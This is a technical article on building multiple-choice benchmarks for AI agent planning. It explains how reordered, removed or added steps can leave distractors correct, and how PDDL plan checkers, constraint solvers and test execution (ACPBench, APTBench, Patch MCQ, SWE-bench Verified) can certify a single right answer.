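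A plan can fail when one step is removed but still work when two are. Salerno and colleagues show this in Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a mechanical arm stacks blocks and can hold only one at a time. Four blocks, A to D, stand on a table, and the goal is to put B on A. One valid plan picks up C, stacks it on D, picks up B and stacks it on A. If only the first step is removed, the arm isn't holding C and can't stack it. If only the second is removed, the arm is still holding C and can't pick up B. If both are removed, the remaining two steps still put B on A.

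A test writer who removes a second step to make an omission more obvious could thus turn a bad plan back into a good one. APTBench's prompt allows this because it asks for plans with one or more essential steps removed. A model that followed the instruction strictly would check the removed steps together as well as one by one.

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless omissions rather than avoiding them. One of its seven tasks asks whether a particular step, or two consecutive steps, can be removed from a plan without making it invalid. Either yes or no can be the correct answer, so the question still works when the original plan contains a redundant step.

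### Extra steps

An added step does harm if it destroys something that a later step needs, or if it undoes the goal. So its effect depends on where it goes. Take the step X that deletes the weights, which could go in any of six places in A-B-C-D-E:

| Place of X | Result |
|---|---|
| Anywhere before D (four places) | Nothing is lost, because D downloads the weights afterwards |
| Between D and E | The evaluation fails |
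| After E | The evaluation has already finished |

This assumes that the delete command does nothing when there are no weights, and that the goal is to finish the evaluation, not to leave the computer ready for the next one. Under these assumptions, only one of the six plans is invalid, even though the added step sounds destructive wherever it appears.

Noor and Siddiqui's account of why steps need an order explains the pattern. One step must precede another if it supplies something the other uses, as D supplies weights to E. An order may also be necessary because a step deletes something that another step uses. The deletion must then come either before the step that supplies the thing or after the step that uses it.

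A harmless extra step makes a plan worse only if plans are judged partly on length. Some extra steps are useful. For example, checking the downloaded weights for damage before the evaluation makes a plan longer but more reliable, so a question about which plan is "best" would have no clear answer unless it stated a criterion.

Plans that researchers treat as correct can also contain useless steps. Armony and colleagues think comparing a model's plan with a single reference is too strict, so they generate five valid plans for each problem and use the one most similar to the model's. In their running example, the chosen reference takes block C off block A and puts it straight back before stacking B on C. The best plan is just the last two steps, which stack B on C.

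### Do two changes guarantee an error?

If one change might be harmless, an obvious remedy is to make two. But two changes can cancel each other out, as an example from Bercher, Haslum and Muise, in *A Survey on Plan Optimization*, shows. In this Blocksworld problem, A starts on top of C, and the goal is to have A on B and D on C. The plan is:

1. Take A off C.
2. Put A on the table.
3. Pick up D.
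4. Stack D on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Removing steps 2 and 5 makes this plan fail, because the arm would still be holding A when it tried to pick up D. If steps 5 and 6 are moved to just after step 2, the plan still works, but steps 2 and 5 become redundant because the arm puts A down and immediately picks it up again. Removing them from the reordered plan gives a shorter plan that works, in which the arm takes A off C, stacks it on B, picks up D and stacks it on C.

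Qin and colleagues, as already mentioned, write that swapping two headings and scrambling some sub-questions "ensures errors" in a research plan. Their own sample plan, for the query "why is so much money being printed", shows that it doesn't. If the program swaps the second and third headings and scrambles the sub-questions under the fourth, the result could be:

1. What printing money means
2. Why money is being printed
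3. How much is being printed, and by whom
4. What the effects are: on inflation, then growth, debt, exchange rates and inequality
5. What the alternatives are

This plan is at least as good as the original. It has the same content, and it reaches the user's question one heading sooner. The section on reasons includes the tools of monetary policy, which are easier to follow once readers know what central banks do. A sensible report would have introduced central banks by then, because the first heading includes how money is created, even though the original plan explains their role under "how much and by whom", which now comes later. Some readers may still prefer the original order, but that is a matter of taste and a weak basis for marking this plan wrong.

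If this is the only harmless pair of the ten possible, and the program picks a pair at random each time, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one of the question's two distractors of this kind uses it. Scrambling the sub-questions barely reduces that chance, because their order hardly matters. Two of the headings also have only two sub-questions each, so a random shuffle leaves the order under each of them unchanged half the time, unless the program rules this out.

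Suppose the first change is harmless with probability *p*, the second with probability *q*, and the two don't affect each other. Both are then harmless with probability *pq*, which is zero only if one of the changes always does damage. Here *p* is about 0.1 and *q* is close to 1, so making both changes is barely more likely to make the plan wrong than swapping the headings alone.

Swapping sub-questions between headings is usually a better way to make a wrong option, but it too can leave the plan correct. In the sample plan, the question about how money printing affects public debt is under "effects", and the question about the risks of money printing is under "alternatives and trade-offs". The plan would still be right if these two were swapped, because those risks can count as effects and the burden of debt is a natural trade-off.

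### Next steps

Judging a single step is harder than judging a whole plan, since one step seldom reaches the goal. The loosest test is whether the agent could still succeed after taking the step. Nearly every step in web research passes this test, because an agent that wastes time on a pointless search can search again. Of the faults APTBench lists, only ending the task too early makes success impossible.

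Exclusive validity is therefore a poor fit for these questions, and strict superiority suits them better. One possible criterion is *r*(*s*), the smallest number of steps the agent still needs after step *s*. In the Abkhazia trajectory, the key after the first search is to look up Badra Gunba's education. That brings up the answer, so the agent only has to end the task and *r* = 1. If the agent instead repeats its search for the winner, it still has to look up his education and then end the task, so *r* is probably 2.

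By this criterion, the key is better than a repeated search, but a search for Gunba's biography could be just as good. Opening an article from the agent's first search could also work, because the article covers who was who in the election, and profiles of candidates often say where they studied. A model told to invent an irrelevant page to open might easily choose that article.

Qin and colleagues say in their instructions that other actions may also be correct, but the model that writes the distractors has only the results of searches the agent actually made. It can avoid an option that is obviously the same search in different words, but it can't determine whether a different search would have led to the answer.

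The instructions also treat repeating a search with slightly different terms as a fault if the earlier search succeeded, which can be hard to judge. In the Abkhazia trajectory, the agent's first search already included "university education" and still returned mostly election news. The correct answer to the next question repeats those two words and replaces the description of the president with his name. Out of context, this correct step looks much like one of the listed faults.

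### Duplicate options and doubtful keys

A distractor is most clearly a right answer when it is identical to the key. Yu and colleagues found this in one of APTBench's bug-fixing questions, where options A and C both read "I need to run the script again." Only A counts as correct, so two models that choose the same step can get different marks.

The duplicate may have arisen because these distractors come from later in the same trajectory, and an agent fixing a bug often runs the same script many times. A simple program could find options with identical wording, but reworded duplicates are harder to detect because only the context shows whether two options, such as "Run the reproduction script again" and "check whether the fix works", describe the same action.

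Whole plans can be duplicates too. A distractor might install the packages in two steps where the key uses one, or describe the download in more detail. The number of steps or the wording would differ, but an agent following either plan would do the same things.

Sometimes the key itself is the problem. Another question that Yu and colleagues single out asks how the project's authors processed a dataset called SceneNN. The key recommends reinstalling a software package, torch_scatter, which doesn't answer the question. The most upvoted reply in a thread, which supplies the key, presumably helped some readers, but they may have had a different problem from the person who started the thread. (A later section covers how common invalid questions are.)

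An answer key can also go out of date. The READMEs behind the setup questions were presumably right when written, but a plan that worked in 2025 may fail a year later because the newest version of a package no longer works with the code. A distractor with an added step that installs an older version might then be the only option that works, even if the model added that step to create a conflict. Specifying the date or package versions in the starting situation could prevent this.

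Even a key that works may not be the best option. In Bäckström's factory, the original plan for the whole car mounts the wheels before the top. Reversing the two saves a good deal of time, because one workstation can inflate the tyres while the other mounts the top. Similarly, in the setup example, if the download can run in the background, A-D-B-C-E starts it earlier than A-B-C-D-E and can finish sooner. If a question asked for the fastest plan, the right answer would then be one of the distractors.

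## Can a formal model of the task prove that only one option works?

A computer can check whether an altered plan still works if someone has written down what each step needs and what it changes. The standard language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task consists of one file that describes the possible actions and another that lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

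PDDL represents each situation, or state, as a set of facts. An action *a* has three parts: its preconditions pre(*a*), which are the facts it needs, the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). An agent can carry out *a* in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that every precondition is among the facts in *s*. The next state is then

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

An action removes its deleted facts from the state, adds its added facts, and leaves everything else the same. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

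### The setup example in PDDL

The setup example needs only five facts about the computer: whether it has the code, the environment, the packages, the weights and the results. At the start it has none of them, and the goal is for it to have the results.

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clone the repository | None | Code | Nothing |
| B: create the environment | None | Environment | Nothing |
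| C: install the requirements | Code, environment | Packages | Nothing |
| D: download the weights | Code | Weights | Nothing |
| E: run the evaluation | Packages, weights | Results | Nothing |
| X: delete the weights | None | Nothing | Weights |

In PDDL, step C looks like this:

```
(:action install-requirements
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (have-code) (have-environment))
  :effect (have-packages))
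```

Suppose a test writer swaps C and D to make a distractor. The trace of A-B-D-C-E is:

| Step | Are its preconditions true? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | It has none | Code |
| B | It has none | Code, environment |
| D | Yes | Code, environment, weights |
| C | Yes | Code, environment, weights, packages |
| E | Yes | Code, environment, weights, packages, results |

The final state includes the results, so the plan is valid and the distractor is a second right answer.

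A-C-B-D-E fails at its second step because C needs both the code and the environment, and after A the computer has only the code. The trace ends there because the update rule gives no next state for an action that can't happen. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) also looks only for the first impossible action, since later errors may just be consequences of it.

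The trace also shows the two errors that a list of dependencies does not. A-B-C-D ends without the results, and in A-B-C-D-X-E the weights are gone before E.

### When can two neighbouring steps change places?

A quick test for some bad distractors is whether two neighbouring steps interfere with each other. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) defines non-interference for actions that happen at the same moment, but the definition also works for neighbouring steps in a list. Two steps don't interfere if neither adds or deletes a fact in the other's preconditions, and neither adds a fact that the other deletes.

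If a plan works with step *a* just before step *b*, and the two don't interfere, it also works with *b* first. Step *a* doesn't change anything *b* needs, so *b* was already possible before *a*. Step *b* doesn't change anything *a* needs either, and the state after both steps is the same in either order. In the plan A-B-C-D-E, A and B don't interfere, and neither do C and D. B and C do interfere, because B adds the environment that C needs, and so do D and E, because D adds the weights that E needs.

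A pass proves that the swapped plan is a bad distractor, but a fail only means that it might be a good one. For example, if the weights were already on the computer, D and E would still fail the test, but A-B-C-E-D would work.

The test also misses working plans made by swapping whole groups of steps, like the lift's two trips in Noor and Siddiqui's example. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared methods for removing unnecessary ordering constraints on 3,345 plans from 46 planning domains. Methods that group steps into blocks found substantially more freedom in the order of steps than methods that guarantee the fewest constraints but keep the plan's existing structure. A list of required orders can therefore exclude plans that work, which is a reason to check each altered plan directly.

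### Certifying a question

A plan checker does the tracing automatically. Most planning competitions use one called VAL. VAL takes the two PDDL files and a plan, checks each action's preconditions in turn, and then checks whether the final state meets the goal (*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, 2025).

The makers of a question can use a checker to certify it as follows:

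1. Write the task and every option in PDDL.
2. Run the checker on every option, including the key.
3. Under exclusive validity, accept the question only if the key passes and every distractor fails.
4. Under strict superiority, compare the costs of the options that pass, and accept the question only if the key passes and costs less than any other.

Suppose a question's key is A-B-C-D-E and its distractors are A-C-B-D-E, A-B-C-E and A-B-D-C-E. The last distractor also works, so the test makers have to reject the question or replace that option. They could replace it with A-B-C-E-D, which fails because E comes before the weights arrive.

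Test makers need to check only the listed options, because a valid plan that isn't among them can't make the key wrong. They don't need a list of all valid plans, which could run to thousands even for a modest task. Four options of five steps each need at most 20 checks of preconditions and four of the goal. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) points out that checking a plan often takes much less computation than finding one.

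An example in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a set of planning tests for language models, shows why test makers need to choose a standard first. The goal is to put an orange block on a red one. The four-step reference plan takes a yellow block off the orange one, puts it down, picks up the orange block, and stacks it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six steps because it also moved the red block to the table first. VAL would accept both plans, so the longer one is a bad distractor under exclusive validity, but it is a good one if the question asks for the fewest steps.

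Test makers need an optimal planner only if a question's answer depends on plans that aren't among the options. To call the key "the cheapest possible plan", they have to show that no other plan has a lower cost. A planner such as Fast Downward can do this by searching for the lowest possible cost. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) grades plans that models write themselves, and it accepts any plan that passes VAL when cost doesn't matter. When cost matters, the plan must also match the lowest cost found by Fast Downward.

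Speed is harder to compare than plan cost because steps can overlap. Suppose A and B take one minute each, C takes five, D takes ten and E takes twenty. These add up to 37 minutes in any order. If D is a download that can run in the background, and E has to wait for it, A-D-B-C-E finishes in 31 minutes and A-B-C-D-E still takes 37. A version of PDDL with start times and durations can express this difference.

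But the question has to specify which steps can overlap. The planner in Edelkamp (2011), *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System*, turns a list of steps into the fastest schedule that their dependencies allow. Under that rule, all five valid orders of the setup example would take 31 minutes, so none would be faster than the others.

The guarantee also depends on the checker. Abdulaziz and Koller note that VAL is written in C++, which makes mistakes hard to rule out, and that some features of PDDL have more than one interpretation. They wrote a checker for plans whose actions have durations and used Isabelle/HOL, a program for machine-checked proofs, to prove that the checker follows their definition of a valid plan. For plans as simple as the setup example, a mistake in the PDDL files is much more likely than a bug in VAL.

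### ACPBench

ACPBench is the most developed example of multiple-choice questions made from formal models. It covers 13 domains: 11 standard planning domains (such as moving cars by ferry), a set of household tasks called ALFWorld, and a new domain in which people swap items. For each domain, Kokel and colleagues took 25 problems of different sizes and used planners to generate 1,000 plans for each.

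These plans supply states and sequences for the questions, and they don't have to include every plan that works. They can also serve as counterexamples. For example, one task asks about landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan. A single successful plan in which a fact is never true proves that the fact isn't a landmark.

The simplest task asks which of four actions is possible in the current state. A program picks one action whose preconditions are all true and three that each have at least one false precondition. In one example, Carol has a frisbee and Alice has a zebra, so they can swap. In each of the three distractors, somebody trades an item they don't have. Choosing the options this way guarantees a single right answer, though the possible action may not help reach a goal.

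In the validation task, the model reads a sequence of actions and picks which of four descriptions fits it. The table gives the method for making each kind of sequence, with an equivalent from the setup example.

| Correct description | How the program makes the sequence | Equivalent in the setup example |
|---|---|---|
| An action is malformed | It replaces one action with a wrongly formed version | A-B-C-D, then "run the weights into the environment" |
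| The actions are well formed, but one is impossible | It tries to replace an action with an impossible one, working back from the end, and stops the sequence there | A-B-C-E |
| Every action is possible, but the sequence misses the goal | It replaces the last part with random possible actions and makes sure they miss the goal | A-B-C-D-X |
| The sequence is a plan that reaches the goal | It uses the original plan | A-B-C-D-E |

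To get A-B-C-E, the program would first look for a step that would be impossible in E's place. It would find none, because every step is possible once the computer has the code, environment, packages and weights. It would then go back to D's position and put E there, which is impossible without the weights.

The four descriptions exclude one another by definition, so the question can't have two right answers. The program labels the right one based on how it made the sequence. However, the model classifies one sequence instead of choosing between several plans. An impossible action always comes last in its sequence, so the model never has to find one in the middle, although a malformed action can be anywhere.

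Kokel and colleagues call a sequence "valid" if its actions are well formed, even if some of them are impossible. Kumar and Cohen call a plan valid if it breaks no rules, even if it never reaches the goal. Anyone who uses the label to certify a question has to check how it is defined, because a sequence can be valid in both senses and still be a wrong option.

A program answers the justification task's questions about removable steps by removing one action, or two consecutive ones, and checking whether the shorter plan still works. A five-step plan needs only nine such checks, five for single steps and four for consecutive pairs. But other combinations of steps may also be removable, and a 20-step plan has over a million possible combinations. To ensure that a plan has no unnecessary steps, a test writer can instead use an optimal plan, provided every action has a positive cost. Removing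 unnecessary steps would lower the plan's total cost, so an optimal plan can't contain any.

### How well do models do on ACPBench?

Most published scores on the multiple-choice questions are from 2024 and 2025. Kokel and colleagues tested 21 language models and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Average over seven tasks | Validation |
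|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.4% | 62.9% |
| o1-preview | 87.3% | 63.1% |

Later results are incomplete. *ProRAC* (2025) gives scores for six of the domains, and on validation these average about 57% for GPT-4o and 73% for a newer model listed as "v3", which ranged from 40% to 100% across domains. IBM's page for the benchmark describes GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, as decent on the multiple-choice questions but weaker at writing answers. Researchers have since turned to *ACPBench Hard*, which uses open-ended answers.

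Models have also become much better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, had models write complete plans for 360 new problems and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. ACPBench's early scores are probably far below what the best models could achieve now, although checking a plan is a different skill from writing one.

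Corrêa and colleagues didn't need distractors, because VAL can grade any plan a language model writes. So a formal model of the task removes one of the main reasons for using multiple choice, but the format is still useful for base models and cheap tests.

### Checking constraints instead of states

Some tests use a list of constraints instead of a full model of states and actions. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called PDoctor. The system generates a request with several tasks and rules about their order, such as "network diagnosis comes after network status check". Each rule becomes a constraint on the tasks' positions, here *position*(diagnosis) > *position*(status check).

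After adding each sentence, PDoctor uses Z3, a logical constraint solver, to make sure that at least one order satisfies all the constraints. The agent then carries out the request with mock tools, which do nothing except log their names when called. The plan is wrong if the logged order breaks any constraint, and any other order is acceptable.

The same check works for options in a multiple-choice question. In the setup example, the constraints are A < C, B < C, A < D, C < E and D < E, where each letter stands for the step's position. A-B-D-C-E satisfies all five. A-C-B-D-E breaks B < C, because B is third and C is second. This check takes less work than a PDDL model, but it only covers the order of steps. PDoctor avoids missing and repeated steps by telling the agent to do every task exactly once.

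PDoctor's constraints are also complete, which is rarely true of a real task's constraints. The tasks are ordinary activities from people's jobs, but their order matters only because the request specifies it. A longer version adds times and durations. For example, a network test has to happen before 15:00. The agent learns how long a task takes only after doing it, so it may have to start again with a different plan.

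Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, apply constraints to puzzles instead of plans. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of short strings with the last one missing. The rows and columns follow hidden rules. For example, the strings might get two characters longer at each step, or contain only digits in ascending order. The model must choose the missing string from eight options.

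A program makes the seven distractors by altering the correct string, and each one must break at least one hidden rule. If the rules require five ascending digits and the answer is 13579, the program might swap two digits to get 13759 or remove one to get 1357. Replacing the 9 with an 8 would break neither rule, so 13578 would be a second right answer unless another rule excluded it. Swapping two independent steps in a plan can also create a second right answer, and the same kind of check prevents both problems.

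Haznitrama and colleagues also had models write the missing string themselves, and a program accepted any string that satisfied the rules. GPT-5 scored 54.0% with options and 60.5% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% with options and 38.5% without them. The two formats therefore aren't interchangeable, even when it is guaranteed that only one option is right.

The guarantee is also incomplete. The distractors break the rules the program used, but the solver sees only eight strings and might find a different rule that fits them equally well. The program checks for some accidental patterns and adds them to its constraints, but it can't check for every rule a person or model might infer.

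### The model and the world

A formal proof covers only what is in the model of the task. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* gives the example of an emergency response plan whose PDDL description has the wrong number of responders or leaves out constraints that people take for granted. VAL would check the plan correctly against that description, but the result might not hold for the actual emergency.

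Such mistakes can make the checker reject a plan that works or accept one that fails. If the evaluation script downloads any missing weights, A-B-C-E works on a real computer, but the checker would reject it, and the makers would certify a question with two right answers. If the download script uses one of the packages from step C, A-B-D-C-E fails in practice, but the checker would accept it, and the makers would throw out a good distractor. The first mistake is worse because it produces an invalid question, while the second only wastes an option.

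Translating the model into ordinary language can also introduce ambiguity. In the PDDL file, a step called "clear the download folder" might delete the weights, but a reader could reasonably assume that the project had already copied them somewhere else. Kokel and colleagues tried having language models write sentence templates for their domains but found the results unreliable, so five researchers wrote the templates by hand. Ji and colleagues restrict their requests to a small set of sentence patterns, partly to avoid ambiguity.

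The question can include the rules so that readers don't have to guess them. PlanBench, for example, explains that the hand can hold only one block and can pick up a block only if it is clear. Including the rules makes the question longer, and the question then tests whether a model can reason from given rules rather than whether it knows how software projects work.

Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in their problems with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-5 then solved 152 problems instead of 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instead of 245. Language models therefore don't rely on the rules alone, and the wording of an option can affect their scores even when the formal task stays the same.

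The biggest limitation is that most agent tasks have no formal model. ACPBench could include ALFWorld because somebody had already described its household tasks in PDDL, using 34 kinds of fact and 19 kinds of action. Each project behind APTBench's setup questions would need its own description of what its scripts require and change. A language model could write these descriptions from the READMEs, but it could miss the same dependencies it misses when writing distractors.

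Web research is even harder to model formally because the effect of a search depends on what it finds, whereas an action in PDDL has known effects. After the first search in the Abkhazia example, nobody could have listed the facts that a search for Gunba's biography would add until they ran it.

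## Can running every option settle which one is right?

Many software plans can be run even though nobody has described them formally. The makers of a question can carry out each option on a real computer and let a verifier, such as the project's tests, decide whether it worked:

1. Put the computer into the starting state.
2. Carry out one option.
3. Run the verifier and record whether the option passed, failed or couldn't be tested.
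4. Restore the starting state and repeat with the next option.

As with a plan checker, they keep the question only if the key passes and every distractor fails. This shows that the key is the one valid option only if the verifier is right about every option. In the formulas below, *R*(*o*) is 1 when option *o* passes and 0 when it fails.

The makers must restore the starting state before running each option. Suppose they run A-B-C-D-E and then run A-B-C-E on the same computer. The second plan never downloads the weights, but the copy from the first plan is still there, so the evaluation works and the makers throw out a good distractor. Failed options can leave traces too. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic repository setup, points out that a failed installation can cause package conflicts that simple undo commands can't reverse. The usual solution is to run each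 option in its own container, an isolated software environment that a computer creates from a saved image and can delete afterwards.

### Patch MCQ

Yu and colleagues use this kind of check to build Patch MCQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about edits to code. They start with successful trajectories from three strong models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Opus-5 and Kimi-K3) on existing coding benchmarks. They replay each trajectory and run the task's tests to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests pass. If *C* is the set of steps that change the code, and *P*ᵢ is the combined effect of all changes up to step *i*, the decisive step is

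*t* = min{*i* ∈ *C* : *R*(*P*ᵢ) = 1}

Suppose an agent changes the code at steps 4, 6, 7 and 9 of a bug fix, and the tests fail after steps 4 and 6 but pass after steps 7 and 9. Step 7 is decisive, so the question shows the trajectory up to step 6 and uses the agent's action at step 7 as the key. An earlier step would make a weaker key because the tests couldn't show that it was better than the alternatives, and by step 9 the task was already solved.

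To get distractors, Yu and colleagues have other models, including Sonnet-5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, write their own action from the same point in the trajectory. They apply each action to the same code and run the same tests. If *Y* is the set of these actions, the possible distractors are

*Y*⁻ = {*y* ∈ *Y* : *R*(*P*ₜ₋₁ + *y*) = 0}

where *P*ₜ₋₁ + *y* is the code just before the decisive step with action *y* applied. Every distractor is therefore a real attempt that failed, whereas no test has ruled out the later steps that serve as distractors in APTBench's next-step questions about bug fixes.

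The check suits only questions that ask which action resolves the task, though, as Patch MCQ does. A good fix may need two edits, and the first alone would fail the tests even though it might be a sensible next step. That edit is a fair distractor in Patch MCQ, but it would be unfair in a question that asked for a reasonable next step.

There are two main sets of questions, each with four options:

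| Source of the tasks | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, original coding tasks with purpose-built verifiers | 756 | 392 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 576 | 249 |

The DeepSWE set has at most two questions per task, and its option lengths are balanced so that always choosing the longest would score exactly 25%. When they could reason before answering, ten base models averaged 41% on this set and 50% on the other. Their scores closely tracked the performance of their post-trained versions (a later section gives the correlations).

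### Finding the decisive step cheaply

Running the tests uses the most resources in building these questions, so Yu and colleagues don't run them after every change. They first test the code after the last change and discard the trajectory if it fails. If it passes, they bisect the remaining changes, testing the code at the halfway point and continuing in the earlier half after a pass or the later half after a failure. A trajectory with 32 changes takes six runs of the tests instead of up to 32.

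Bisection reliably finds the first passing change only if the tests keep passing after every later change, but an agent can make a change that breaks them again. Suppose a trajectory has eight changes, and the tests pass after changes 3, 6, 7 and 8. Bisection tests change 8, which passes, then 4, which fails, then 6, which passes, and then 5, which fails. It picks change 6, although change 3 was the first to pass.

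This error is less serious than it sounds, because bisection always ends on a change that passes the tests right after a state that fails them. Change 6 is therefore still a valid key according to the tests, and the distractors still start from code that doesn't work. But the trajectory in the question contains a working fix that the agent later broke, which could give the answer away. Yu and colleagues have a slower mode that checks the changes one by one, but they used bisection for all their published results.

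### A test that didn't run is not a failure

A test run can break down for reasons unrelated to the option, such as a lost network connection or a full disk. If the test makers count this as a failure, a correct edit can be used as a distractor. Breakdowns rarely make a bad option pass, so the errors they cause are mostly questions with two right answers.

Yu and colleagues therefore record "could not run" separately from "failed", and discard the trial when the verifier couldn't run. They also stop a replay with an error if a command doesn't match the recorded one, because otherwise the trajectory in the question could describe different files from the ones the options were tested on.

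A similar problem arose when base models wrote their own continuations. An overloaded server returned nothing, and the scoring software counted the missing answers as failures. As a result, one model scored zero, but it scored 34.7% in a rerun under normal conditions.

The cleaning step also needs care. Before an agent starts, Yu and colleagues reset the project's files to the original version but deliberately keep files that version control ignores. These include compiled parts of the software. Without them, the tests couldn't load the package, so every option would fail, including the key.

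### APTBench's failed patches

Qin and colleagues also ran some of their options. For each of APTBench's 232 bug-fixing questions, they gave several models a problem from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues, and the file containing the bug. The distractors are patches (proposed code changes) that failed to solve the problem, and the key is the benchmark's human-written reference patch. For the 1,060 test-writing questions, the distractors are tests that failed to reproduce the bug, and the key is the benchmark's test patch.

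Checking a test takes two runs, because a good test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. A test that crashes because of a typo also fails on the faulty code, so only the second run shows that it is useless.

Running the distractors didn't prevent invalid questions. In their audit, Yu and colleagues classified 27.2% of the bug-fixing questions and 42.5% of the test-writing questions as invalid, but they don't break down the reasons for most of these. The tests themselves are likely one cause.

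### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified runs two groups of tests on each edit, and the edit must pass both. As OpenAI explained when it introduced the set in 2024, tests in the first group fail before the fix and should pass after it. Tests in the second group pass before the fix and should still pass afterward, which checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

Either kind of mistake by the tests can spoil a question, but the effect depends on the option:

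| Mistake | If the option is the intended key | If the option is a possible distractor |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reject correct work | The makers lose a good question | A right answer becomes a distractor |
| The tests accept faulty work | The key is wrong | The makers lose a good distractor |

There is strong evidence that tests reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. The company chose problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems:

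- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, because they required details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for features the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because a flawed test is one reason a model might keep failing. But three experts had already reviewed and passed each of these problems, so careful reading alone had missed many flaws.

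One of the narrow tests belongs to a task about pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code. The task is to make pyreverse read Python's type hints, notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. A solution that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In a multiple-choice question, that solution would be a distractor, and a model that chose it would lose a mark for a correct answer.

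The key in such a question might also depend on what a model remembers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A model that remembers the name get_annotation is more likely to pass the tests, so the key is more likely to come from its trajectory.

A task about the mathematics library SymPy has the opposite fault. The original code change fixed three problems in one function, but the task describes only one. The tests check all three, so a model can fix the described problem and still fail.

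### Better models can make worse distractors

Even a small rate of false rejections can affect many questions, because the makers build their distractors only from rejected work. Suppose a share *c* of the candidate edits are correct, the tests wrongly reject a share *r* of the correct ones, and they reject all the faulty ones. The share of rejected edits that are actually correct is

*cr* / (*cr* + 1 − *c*)

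If 60% of the edits are correct and the tests wrongly reject 2% of those, about 3% of the rejected edits are correct. A question with three such distractors has roughly a 9% chance of including a second right answer. If stronger models write the edits and 90% are correct, the share of rejected edits that are correct rises to 15% and the chance of a second right answer rises to 39%, even though the tests still wrongly reject only 2% of correct edits.

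These figures treat the errors as independent. In practice, errors would cluster in tasks with bad tests, so they would affect fewer questions, but some of those questions could have several right answers.

Test makers could catch many of these cases by looking at why an edit failed. A missing function that the task never mentions is a poor reason to call an edit wrong, while a wrong output on an example from the task description is a good reason. The same failure in edits from several strong models is also suspicious.

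A faulty key is harder to detect. A test suite tries only some of the inputs a program could receive, and an edit can pass by handling just those. In Patch MCQ, the agent's later edits may help reveal a faulty key. Yu and colleagues leave out everything after the decisive step because later changes may be unrelated to the task. But an agent may also keep editing because it has noticed that its first passing version fails on a case the tests don't cover. The makers could compare the code at the decisive step with the final version and review any differences.

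### Running altered setup plans

Qin and colleagues don't describe running the altered plans in APTBench's setup questions, but a related benchmark from the same company shows how this could be done. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) used two language models to write 1,772 faulty versions of READMEs from 323 repositories, with two deliberate errors in each. The errors included wrong commands, wrong file paths and steps in the wrong order, such as installing packages before creating the environment for them.

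Another model then turned each faulty README into a script, and a program ran the script in a container. If the setup still worked and passed its test, the error didn't count. This check, a language-model filter, and human review together removed almost a third of the READMEs, leaving 1,230, even though the models had been specifically told to introduce errors.

Kuang and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write the scripts because a stronger one might quietly correct the error. A capable agent running APTBench's distractors might likewise notice that A-B-C-E has no weights, download them, and report that the plan works. But a weak model can write a broken script for a good plan, which would make a harmless change look harmful.

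APTBench could largely avoid this choice, because its extraction prompt already produces a list of commands that matches the steps of the correct plan. A program could reorder or delete the commands in the same way as the steps, without asking a model to interpret the altered plan. Only inserted steps and steps with no command of their own would need new code.

Putting two errors in one README can also make a harmless change count as an effective error. Kuang and colleagues count an error as effective if the setup fails with it and gets past the affected step once the error is repaired. Suppose an early change is harmless and a later one is harmful. The setup fails because of the later change, and after the early one is "repaired", the setup gets past that step, as it would have anyway. The harmless change therefore meets both conditions. The later reviews might catch it, but a test with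 one change per plan would avoid the problem.

### What counts as a working setup?

Setup plans also need a verifier, and the convenient verifiers are weak. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) notes that 90% of the repositories in the SetupX study passed a check that looked for missing packages without running anything, but only 38% passed when a program imported the packages in the container. Repo2Run, another automatic setup system, checks that the testing tool can find the project's tests but doesn't run them.

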